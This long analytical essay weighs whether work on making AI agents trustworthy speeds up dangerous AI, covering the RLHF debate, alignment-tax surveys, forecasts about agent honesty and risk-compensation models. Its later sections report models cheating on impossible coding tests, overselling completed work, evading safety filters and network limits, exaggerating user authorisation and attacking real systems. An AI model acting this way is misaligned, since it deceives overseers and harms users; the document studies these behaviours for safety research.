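A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that faster AI progress leaves less time to campaign for a pause, raise money for a promising alignment technique, or develop technology to verify how others use their computing power. This argument doesn't rely on any theory of how alignment research develops.

The post compares this with the effective altruist idea that someone who earns enough to pay ten charity workers can do more good by funding them than by becoming one. A person who speeds up AI does the reverse, in effect taking workers away from every project that needs the time. Suppose a thousand people are working on treaties, verification and similar projects. If dangerous AI arrives one day sooner, they lose 1,000 days of work, or about 2.7 person-years. A safety project could easily take less effort than that.

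Better agents would make up some of the lost time, but more for some tasks than others. They could help engineers design verification devices, but governments would still need months or years to agree on using the devices. According to the post, more capable AI probably wouldn't help campaigners for a pause at all. AI companies have the most computing power and may keep their best models to themselves, so they would be better equipped to argue against a pause.

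The post argues against the proposal to improve particular AI abilities that safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning or judgement on questions with no agreed answer, rather than against trust work. Its author expects those abilities to matter for capabilities research too, and thinks they will probably arrive without help from safety researchers, either as models grow or because companies train for them. The author thinks a bigger obstacle to a handoff is that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems trustworthy enough. Current systems can flatter, mislead and depart from the behaviour their developers intended.

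This makes the post hard to cite in support of avoiding trust work. The author recommends working on alignment directly and says that the capabilities externalities are limited by comparison. The author counts making models less prone to reward hacking as alignment work, but says it could also make research agents easier to use for purposes other than safety. The author considers it reasonable to worry about research that makes products a little better aligned without attempting the core problem, but cautiously supports such work because partial fixes will be welcome if nobody finds a complete one.

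The post's author prefers efforts to stop models from recognising safety tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test, so this work makes the results more believable, and it seems unlikely to save a capabilities team much time. The author argues that the riskier projects take unnecessary risks when other projects look equally promising, but doesn't claim to know that they do harm overall. This gives researchers with several good options a reason to pick a project with a smaller externality, though the reason is weaker for those whose skills suit trust work and little else.

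One of the post's arguments does apply directly to trust work. People who want to build safety-relevant abilities tend to say that the research is easy to make progress on and that companies are neglecting it. When someone raises the danger of speeding up capabilities, the same people say that companies have already made the easy advances. If the two kinds of research overlap, it is hard to maintain both claims. Similarly, a researcher who expects her method to make agents much more honest should expect capabilities teams to benefit from it, unless those teams would have had something as good without her.

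The best reply is again that the size of the effect matters. If a project brings dangerous AI forward by an hour, the thousand people in the example lose about six weeks of work between them, and a useful safety project could easily make up for that. Some projects also gain time. In the discussion of Soares's appeal, one participant considered ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Its tests of GPT-4 may have given the developers of AutoGPT, an early AI agent, the idea for their program. The participant guessed that this made at most a few weeks' difference, because others were already building similar programs, and thought the evaluations had strong benefits. Clear evidence of danger can persuade governments to regulate, which might delay dangerous AI by far more than a few weeks.

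Work that makes agents trustworthy is less likely to have this benefit. Tests that show an agent hiding its failures might alarm a regulator, but training the agent to stop hiding them gives the regulator less reason for alarm.

### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

Most alignment researchers do not seem to think they should avoid all work that might advance capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in 2024, describes a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". Respondents expected their colleagues to be significantly more hostile to advancing capabilities than they were, so some researchers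 may be avoiding projects partly because they overestimate how much their peers would disapprove.

The survey is weaker evidence about trust work. Nearly all alignment research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so someone could reject the statement and still refuse a project whose main near-term effect is to speed up an AI company. Christiano would presumably have disagreed with the statement, and Soares might have too. The sample is also narrow. Researchers on grants probably include few employees of the large AI companies, who know the most about how those companies use alignment work, and the sample would miss people who left the field because of this problem. The post gives no response rate. Few respondents in 2024 can have been thinking about agents that run experiments overnight.

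The survey draws a more ambitious conclusion from it. An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Alignment researchers have usually hoped to reduce this tax to zero, so that nobody has a reason to skip alignment. The survey argues that a negative tax, where alignment makes the system more capable, would be even better. It assumes that commercial pressure will keep producing more powerful AI. A company that cares little about safety may ignore a technique with zero tax, but competition will force it to adopt one that improves its product. In the survey's best case, the technique would also remove the risk of human extinction.

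Their main example is RLHF, which all the leading developers adopted because it made models more useful. They admit it probably won't be enough for much more powerful systems. They also say it would be unwise to keep advancing capabilities before a robust technique of this kind exists, and they worry about people passing off capabilities work as safety work.

Honest reporting is a good example of a negative tax, since even a company indifferent to safety would want the hours it saves. For someone who believes that companies will build powerful AI regardless, this commercial value is an argument for choosing trust work.

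One commenter on the post objected that RLHF combines two aims, since the people rating a model's answers usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a company told them to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably be no less capable, so the safety part of the training still imposes an alignment tax. Another commenter said that this tax should include what the company could have gained by spending the same money on capabilities. The authors replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities.

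A third commenter distinguished two questions covered by the phrase "alignment tax": whether alignment research makes AI less useful on average, and whether a safe version of very powerful AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. Even if the research makes AI more useful, the safe version may still be harder to build. The authors accepted this. Christiano had made a similar point in response to Altman's interview. He argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't make them any safer.

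Honest reporting could fail in this way. A company might adopt it everywhere and reach very powerful AI sooner, with agents that describe their coding errors truthfully but are no safer when a mistake could be catastrophic. Companies are likely to adopt trust work because it is commercially appealing, which also gives them a reason to fund it themselves.

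## Would AI companies do the work anyway, and what does RLHF show?

A safety researcher who finds a way to make agents more honest hasn't sped anything up or made anyone safer if an AI company would have found an equally good method at the same time. Her work has an effect only if it comes before the company's or differs from it.

Let d be her head start in months. During that time, her method speeds up capabilities research by a fraction s and safety research by a fraction b. In Christiano's formula, X is the amount of safety progress that makes up for one unit of acceleration, so the value of her work is

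value = d(b − Xs)

In an earlier illustration, a capabilities team worked 11% faster once it spent less time checking agents and redoing their work. A three-month head start would give that team about ten days of extra progress, and a three-year head start would give about four months. The safety team's gain grows with the head start in the same way.

To the extent that others would do the work anyway, its harm and benefit therefore shrink by the same proportion. This can make a harmful project unimportant, which is a reason to spend the year on something else, but it can't make the project good, because d doesn't affect the sign of b − Xs. A reader made a similar point to Christiano in 2023, arguing that his work on RLHF was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work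 in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner. Any harm still has to be compared with the benefits.

The formula leaves out differences that remain after the head start ends. Suppose the company's method works only for software, while the researcher's also works for arguments about how a future AI might deceive people. Safety researchers would still have that advantage after the company caught up on software.

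### How RLHF became a product

RLHF is a good historical test because alignment researchers developed it and AI companies then wanted it. In RLHF, people pick the better of two answers from a language model. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is practical because the reward model can score far more answers than people have time to read.

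Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it up at OpenAI in 2017. He considered testing it with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people, which worked surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, a colleague, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team. Its next paper made the method look ready for products, and some of the team then began building them. Christiano left in early 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

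He worked on RLHF partly to show that models could learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought impractical. He wasn't trying to build a product. He expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble with powerful systems, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and a deceptive AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, but these also required models to learn from expensive human judgements.

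In 2023 Christiano defended building RLHF as a basis for harder alignment work. He argued that few people will take an interest in fixing RLHF's future flaws if nobody has built it or seen the flaws. Building it also taught alignment researchers how to turn a theory into a working system. He thought that a field that avoided everything useful would miss that experience and later have great trouble putting its ideas into practice.

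But he also admitted that the early start had achieved less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He had expected debate and similar methods to begin producing interesting results with a small version of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He said the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work with smaller models. In the formula's terms, d may have been several years, but b was small for most of that time.

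Christiano thought the harm was small too, as he did for safety research in general. He guessed, calling the estimate "wild", that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would make later progress more sudden. People would underestimate what AI could do, then invest heavily to catch up once they found out. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Christiano would rather see the first transformative AI come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one, because a company that already spends heavily can't scale up as abruptly. He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

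Agents could create an overhang of this kind. In the earlier example, a single improvement in honesty turned a task nobody would delegate into one clearly worth delegating. If companies build increasingly skilled agents that nobody trusts and then suddenly make them honest, people might hand them a great deal of research within weeks.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture in February 2023, rejects Christiano's argument about overhangs, arguing that using up an overhang is the same as discovering AI capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason in steps before it answers. For a few years, the technique was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game. When it became widely known, companies trained their models to use it, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture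 concludes that the delay drastically slowed progress. But the example doesn't show whether progress was then more abrupt than it would otherwise have been, which was Christiano's concern.

### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the harm was small. In reply to Christiano, he estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

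Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. He said that if other important events in AI were credited on the same scale, the total would be many times the investment that people were trying to explain. Habryka then explained his estimate, starting from total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023. He guessed that the total varies by about half from year to year, depending on the market and on which products take off, and that products account for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, and he thought ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years.

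Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. He said he would probably accept $10 billion out of such a large total, or 2–5%. He also pointed out a flaw in his objection, which was that some events raise investment and others lower it, so they partly cancel. A hundred independent events that each move investment by $10 billion, up or down, would typically move the total by only about $100 billion.

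The two still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | No figure |
| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |

By Habryka's figures, RLHF brought powerful AI closer by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only one person's contribution, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other.

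Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI development differ mainly because Habryka thought much of the new investment would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. Christiano had estimated that a 2–5% rise in investment would speed up development by one or two weeks, and multiplying that by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race between companies, which raised his average estimate.

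RLHF's share of the blame depends on what OpenAI would have released without it. Christiano believed that people were reacting to a free, convenient chat interface and to several years of progress they hadn't noticed. He thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success with supervised learning, by training the model to imitate examples of good conversations. As evidence, he cited comparisons that found real but modest differences between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and its predecessor, which was trained without it. Another participant in the discussion noted that OpenAI might have changed other things between the two models.

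Habryka thought supervised learning would have made it much harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, and he considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. In February 2023, Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. A commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka said that if that was true, RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

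The Sydney case is weak evidence because the account of its training was a guess. It still shows how comparing average answers could underestimate RLHF's commercial value, since a company may withdraw a chatbot that usually answers well but occasionally threatens someone. Similarly, a few unreported failures can make delegating to an agent a waste of time, so a small change in its average score may come with a large change in how much work people give it.

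Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. This did not persuade Habryka, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's group. The only other capabilities-focused lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

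Christiano thought that even without ChatGPT, people would have noticed how good language models had become when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months, and Christiano thought a one-year rise in investment would speed up AI development by less than a week.

Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, people had argued that RLHF couldn't be an important commercial bottleneck, because if it were, companies would already have been working on it. He believed Christiano had argued this too, but said he might be misremembering. The argument holds only if companies notice what is valuable. If they had overlooked RLHF, safety researchers had a head start, and their work had larger effects, both good and bad, than the argument implied.

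Neither of them could observe what would have happened without RLHF, so their estimates are informed guesses, but the estimates probably agree well enough to rule out an effect of years. However, the harm from a week's acceleration has changed since Christiano did the work. He thought it was minor partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk from AI. Losing a week now would take about 19 person-years of work from the thousand people in the earlier example, whose projects need time. Christiano also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, which makes a week now more valuable than a week in 2018.

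### Safety that the market pays for

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He argued that alignment methods make AI more attractive to customers and investors, more acceptable to governments, and easier to build other products on. He likened them to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, since nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

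Nielsen thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much RLHF would hasten dangerous AI, but he did not conclude that people should give up practical alignment work. Such work may be the only way to build safe systems, and researchers learn faster when they can test their ideas on real ones. He called this an "alignment dilemma" and said he was torn.

Two years later, Nielsen (2025) was more critical, describing alignment work in *ASI existential risk* as "market-supplied safety". He mainly worries that artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) would make catastrophic weapons much easier to develop, even if people stayed in control of it. Alignment work reduces the risk of losing control, but it also brings that power closer. The market supplies too little of other kinds of safety, such as stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. He wrote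 that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction or a similarly bad outcome more likely, and that he desperately hoped he was wrong.

The comparison with Tay exaggerates what one researcher can change, because it contrasts ChatGPT with a world in which nobody fixed chatbots. If one researcher had stayed out of the field, the fix would have come slightly later or been slightly cruder. If Nielsen is right that the market supplies this kind of safety, it would supply most of it without her, so her work would add little safety and speed up AI only a little. His practical advice doesn't depend on the size of these effects, because he recommends work that strengthens governance and defences outside AI companies, which few companies will pay for.

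*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture's reply to Christiano, challenges the assumption that the market would have supplied RLHF on time. It points out that markets become efficient only when enough well-informed people compete. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure. Someone might have developed RLHF eventually, but an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to anyone else for years.

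Conjecture also argues that small early gains have large effects because progress is exponential until a line of research runs out. It illustrates this with a hypothetical graph in which a slight early increase brings catastrophe significantly closer. Exponential growth alone doesn't have this effect. If capability grows at a rate g, raising it by a fraction ε today brings every later milestone forward by

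ln(1 + ε) / g

If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain brings each milestone forward by about five days, whether it was one year away or twenty, even though the resulting difference in capability keeps growing.

Early capability gains do more harm if they also make capabilities grow faster. ChatGPT may have done this by attracting investment. Work on making agents trustworthy could do it by speeding up the research that produces the next model, though only until the company would have found a similar method anyway.

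Conjecture also warns that these accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused them in the same way. If a hundred researchers each brought dangerous AI three days closer, together they would bring it about ten months closer. The total would be smaller if several of them worked on the same problem, because a company can only save the same few months once. Even so, the small size of one researcher's effect is a poor defence when hundreds of people rely on it.

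It concludes that researchers should have an overwhelming case before they advance capabilities for the sake of alignment. Any group can advance them without asking the others, so the most optimistic group may act even when most would object. People who argue for advancing capabilities also stand to gain far more money and prestige than those who argue against it. This is a good reason to distrust a convenient claim that others would do the work anyway, though it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

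### What companies are likely to fix in agents

Companies have stronger reasons to make agents honest today than they had to develop RLHF in 2017. They sell agents and use them in their own research, so misleading reports cost them money. OpenAI, for example, developed its confession training itself. The more visible faults of coding agents now create the commercial pressure that Conjecture described as lacking in early machine learning.

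In his April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the faults he had seen in Claude would become much rarer, or at least stop being among the main obstacles to using agents. He gave a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. He thought agents were more likely to stop abandoning tasks for no good reason than to stop overselling their work.

These forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the new agents as Greenblatt's were for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The tasks must also be as hard to check as his were, and as far from what Anthropic mainly trains its models to do. So an agent that did his original tasks perfectly in April 2027 would not be enough to prove him right.

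He expects much less improvement on the tasks that are hardest to check. On these tasks, human experts often disagree, a program cannot judge the result, and checking the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. He thinks similar faults will very likely persist on them. With less confidence, he expects the faults to persist on tasks that an expert can check only slowly, even with help from AI. He also expects subtler versions of these faults on easier tasks.

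The forecasts give a rough idea of how much of a head start a researcher might have over AI companies. Suppose she needs six months to develop a fix for coding agents, and the 70% chance that companies will greatly reduce the problem is spread evenly over the year. Then there is a 35% chance that companies do so before she finishes and her work adds little, and a 35% chance that she finishes first, by three months on average. In the remaining 30% of cases, companies need more than a year, so her head start is at least six months.

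If her head start in those slow cases averaged 18 months, her expected head start overall would be about six and a half months, with more than four-fifths of it coming from the slow cases. So most of her expected effect, good or bad, comes from the possibility that companies struggle. Greenblatt thinks they might fail even at the profitable part of the work. But if a company with far more staff and chips couldn't solve a problem, she might not be able to either.

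Companies will have to solve much of the problem before they can fully automate capabilities research. Greenblatt describes four ways they might do it, which differ greatly in how much they would help safety research.

A company could collect good training data for the tasks its capabilities researchers care about, as long as the results are fairly easy to verify. Its agents might learn, for example, to report honestly whether a new training method reduced a model's errors. This would help safety researchers with similar work, such as training a program to detect dangerous requests. But the agents might be no more trustworthy than before when judging whether an argument about deceptive AI is sound.

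Companies could also avoid much of the problem by directing AI research towards scores that are easy to measure. Agents that were extremely good at raising those scores might advance the research even if they did many harder-to-check parts badly. Greenblatt expects this not to help with safety work that is hard to check. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace on well-defined tasks is consistent with this possibility, but it doesn't show that companies will continue this way.

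Scalable oversight would help safety research more. These methods let people judge work they couldn't judge on their own, for instance by having one AI criticise another's answer. One example is debate, which Christiano hoped RLHF would lead to. Greenblatt imagines companies using such methods where human experts mostly agree about what good work looks like. He thinks this would help with parts of safety research but fall far short of what a handoff requires, because a handoff includes confusing questions that experts disagree about.

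Fourth, companies might rely on generalisation. A model would learn to do honest, careful work on tasks that people can check and then behave the same way on tasks they can't. Greenblatt thinks this would probably solve most or all of the problem for safety research too, provided the model isn't scheming (pretending to be aligned so it can gain power later). By default, generalisation would do very little about scheming, although very strong methods of this kind might help.

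A researcher's contribution depends on which of these happens. If honest behaviour generalises, companies will give safety researchers most of what they need while pursuing their own goals, and she can only speed this up. If companies instead rely on easy-to-check data and scores, nobody may work on the hard-to-check tasks unless she does. Her head start on those tasks could last for years, even if a company would have matched her work on honest coding reports within weeks. Greenblatt wants safety researchers to concentrate on hard-to-check tasks mainly because he doubts that commercial incentives will push companies to build agents that can work alone on questions such as how to align AI far more capable than people.

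### Model reports since April

Six months after Greenblatt made his forecasts, most of the evidence about them comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The system card for one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, came out shortly before his essay. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card's results, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the instructions told the models not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. Greenblatt had described a rate of about 20% as similar to the rates of earlier models, but it is little more than half the rate for Opus 4.6.

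Given the same kind of instruction, Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. So Anthropic was already reducing some of the cheating when Greenblatt made his forecast.

Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview would be somewhat better behaved on tasks like his, but not hugely so. He pointed out that a fixed set of test tasks gets easier for each new model, so it covers less of the difficult work where he saw most of the faults. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview was mocked by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo* gives him some support. Its author read ten pages about Mythos Preview's misalignment in the later system card for Opus 4.7 and found them similar in spirit to Greenblatt's description. But this is one reader's impression, developed with help from Opus 4.7 itself.

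Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less likely overall to claim misleadingly that it had completed a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. The card also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Such overconfidence resembles Greenblatt's complaint that agents almost never express doubt about the quality of their own work, though answering a question and reporting on a long project are different tasks.

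Models have also continued to exceed their limits to finish a task. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, about the same rate as for Mythos 5, an earlier model. A review of Anthropic's September system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes similar behaviour in Mythos 5.1, which sometimes exaggerated what the user had authorised it to do. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

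Mythos 5 had attacked real systems after being told to carry out a cyberattack as part of a security test. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulation of this incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates Anthropic considered concerning. In the original incidents, Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it had done. An agent can evidently be open about its actions and still do things nobody authorised, so progress in reducing overselling may not bring equal progress in keeping agents within their limits.

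These results favour Greenblatt's 70% forecast more than his 45% one. Cheating and false claims of success have become less common in Anthropic's tests, but overconfidence and unauthorised shortcuts persist. To test either forecast fairly, someone would have to give the new models tasks as hard for them as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's tests also provide little evidence about tasks on which experts disagree, where he expected the least improvement.

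The Opus 5 card makes it easier to predict what companies will work on without outside help. It includes separate tests for reporting flawed results uncritically, for overconfidence and for lazy investigation, all close to faults that Greenblatt described. A safety researcher who starts work now on these faults in ordinary coding will be competing with a company that already measures them, so any lead she gains will probably be short.

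## Can more trustworthy agents raise the risk of catastrophe?

Making agents more trustworthy can do harm even if it doesn't speed up the development of more powerful AI. People who trust their agents more give them more to do, so the agents have more chances to cause damage. Suppose an agent causes a serious incident, such as deleting a customer's data, in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and a company delegates 1,000 tasks a month. If a new training method halves the rate and the company responds by delegating 3,000 tasks a month, the expected number of incidents rises from 2 to 3 a month.

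The total number of incidents caused by agents rises whenever the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the incident rate falls. But a fair comparison also counts the incidents people would have caused by doing the extra 2,000 tasks themselves. If people would have caused 1 per 1,000 tasks, the combined monthly total was 4 before the new method and 3 after it, so the method helped. This comparison works for incidents that people can also cause, such as deleted data, but not for disasters that only an AI could cause, such as an agent escaping its developer's control.

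Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the Effective Altruism Forum contributor trammell cites Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no compensation. Trammell thinks that may be because drivers take a long time to notice that their cars are safer, whereas they would obviously drive more carefully if the steering wheel had metal spikes pointing at their chests.

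The World Economic Forum describes an experiment in which roofers working six metres up in virtual reality took 55% more risk when wearing full safety gear. This doesn't show that they would have been hurt more often, since the gear also protects them.

A company can respond to safer agents much faster than drivers respond to safer cars, because it can start more copies of an agent the same day. The response may also be abrupt. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model of delegation, a small improvement can lead people to hand over a whole class of tasks.

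### A single developer

The forum post works out how far one developer would push an AI system after outside researchers had made such systems safer. The developer chooses C, which measures how capable the system is and how widely people use it. S is the amount of safety work the researchers have done. The chance of survival, meaning that the system doesn't cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction, is

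e^(−C/S)

Survival is certain when C is zero. It becomes less likely as C rises, but more slowly if S is large. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without the risky system than a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The developer therefore tries to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the benefit in proportion to 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival in proportion to 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or stays at zero if S is less than k. Above zero, the chance of survival is then

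e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then about 37% however much safety work researchers do, because the developer offsets every improvement by building a more powerful system. If k is positive, meaning the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Trammell considers this the typical case. Safety work consistently lowers the risk only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

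These results assume that the developer can always gain by raising C. In practice there is a limit, because more powerful systems cost more and people can use only so much of what they offer. The table shows what happens if k is 1 and C cannot exceed 3.

| Safety work (S) | Developer's choice (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
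| 16 | 3 | 83% |

In the first row, the technology is at first too dangerous for the developer to use. Safety work makes it worth using, which adds risk until S reaches 4. After that, the developer has nothing to gain by pushing further, so further safety work lowers the risk. Trammell gives aviation as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further work made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from a recklessly flown plane.

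Safety work is therefore most likely to backfire when a developer is holding back a lot because of the danger. A commenter on the post doubted that any AI company was doing so in 2024. The post's author agreed, but expected this to change once AI systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 suggest that the change has begun, though a company that stops some of its training for two weeks may still be holding back only a little.

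In this model, the developer is always better off by its own standards when S rises. Between the second and third rows, its expected benefit rises from about 1.2 to 1.9, even though survival becomes less likely. But if someone gains as much from AI as the developer does and values life without AI at 10 instead of 1, their expected benefit would fall from about 6.7 to 6.1. So risk compensation does harm mainly when the developer cares less about a catastrophe than other people do, or underestimates how likely it is.

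### Developers in competition

A developer with rivals has a further reason to respond to a safety gain by building a more powerful system. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study this in their 2022 model of the safety-performance tradeoff. Modeling Cooperation, which built an interactive version with Trager, introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems cheaply and tell every company, but several years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before.

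In the model, each company has a curve showing the best performance it can achieve at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and is more likely to beat its rivals. The discovery raises the whole curve, so a company could keep the same performance and be safer. But it could also choose higher performance, and competition pushes it to do so.

A simple example shows how the benefit can disappear entirely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that a developer's chance of winning a race is its share of the competitors' total performance. Suppose two developers compete under this rule, C is their performance, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the same survival formula applies as before. A developer values winning at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and losing to the rival at 1 − g, so g measures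 how much it minds losing.

When the two are level, a small increase in C improves a developer's prospects by g/(4C), because it is more likely to win, and worsens them by 1/(2S), because its system is more dangerous. Setting these equal gives

C = gS/2

and a chance of survival of e^(−g/2). S has dropped out, so safety work makes no difference. If losing is as bad as a catastrophe (g = 1), the chance of survival is 61% however good the safety methods are. It rises to 78% if losing is half as bad, and with five developers instead of two it falls from 61% to 45%. In this example, performance is useful only for winning, so a developer with no rivals would take no risk at all.

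Better safety methods help once companies reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where higher performance is prohibitively expensive. If C were capped at 2 in the example, with g at 1, safety work would begin to lower the risk once S passed 4. At an S of 8, the chance of survival would be 78%. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already building the most powerful systems they can.

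In the safety-performance tradeoff model, better safety methods can raise the total risk only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that risk can rise under broader conditions. They model two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state learns more over time and decides in each period whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster for both.

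In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, neither state deploys it. Below about 17%, both always do. Safety researchers who lowered that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, and only further improvements would bring the overall risk back down.

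In this model, more hostility between the states never lowers the overall risk and often raises it. Greater hostility also makes safety research more likely to help, because very hostile states would deploy the dangerous version even without safety improvements. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share small safety advances until they add up to a large one. Another option is to make a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one.

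The kind of race also matters. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. If companies also respond more to their position in the race than to the level of danger, a safer method would change their behaviour less than these models predict.

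### Actual and visible harm

How much people delegate depends on how often they think agents cause harm, which may differ from the actual rate. The table extends the earlier example with invented figures for how people respond.

| Effect of the new method | Incidents per 1,000 tasks | Tasks delegated | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Halves the rate | 1 | 3,000 | 3 |
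| Hides incidents | 2 | 3,000 | 6 |
| Reveals incidents | 2 | 500 | 1 |

A method that only hides incidents is much worse than one that reduces them, because people delegate more even though the agents are no safer. The single-developer model gives a similar result. Suppose S is 2 and k is 1, so the chance of survival is 61%. If a method convinces the developer that S is 4 when it is still 2, the developer raises C from 1 to 3 and the chance of survival falls to 22%. If the method had actually doubled S, the chance would have been 47%. Trammell therefore recommends safety work that lowers risk by more than people think it does.

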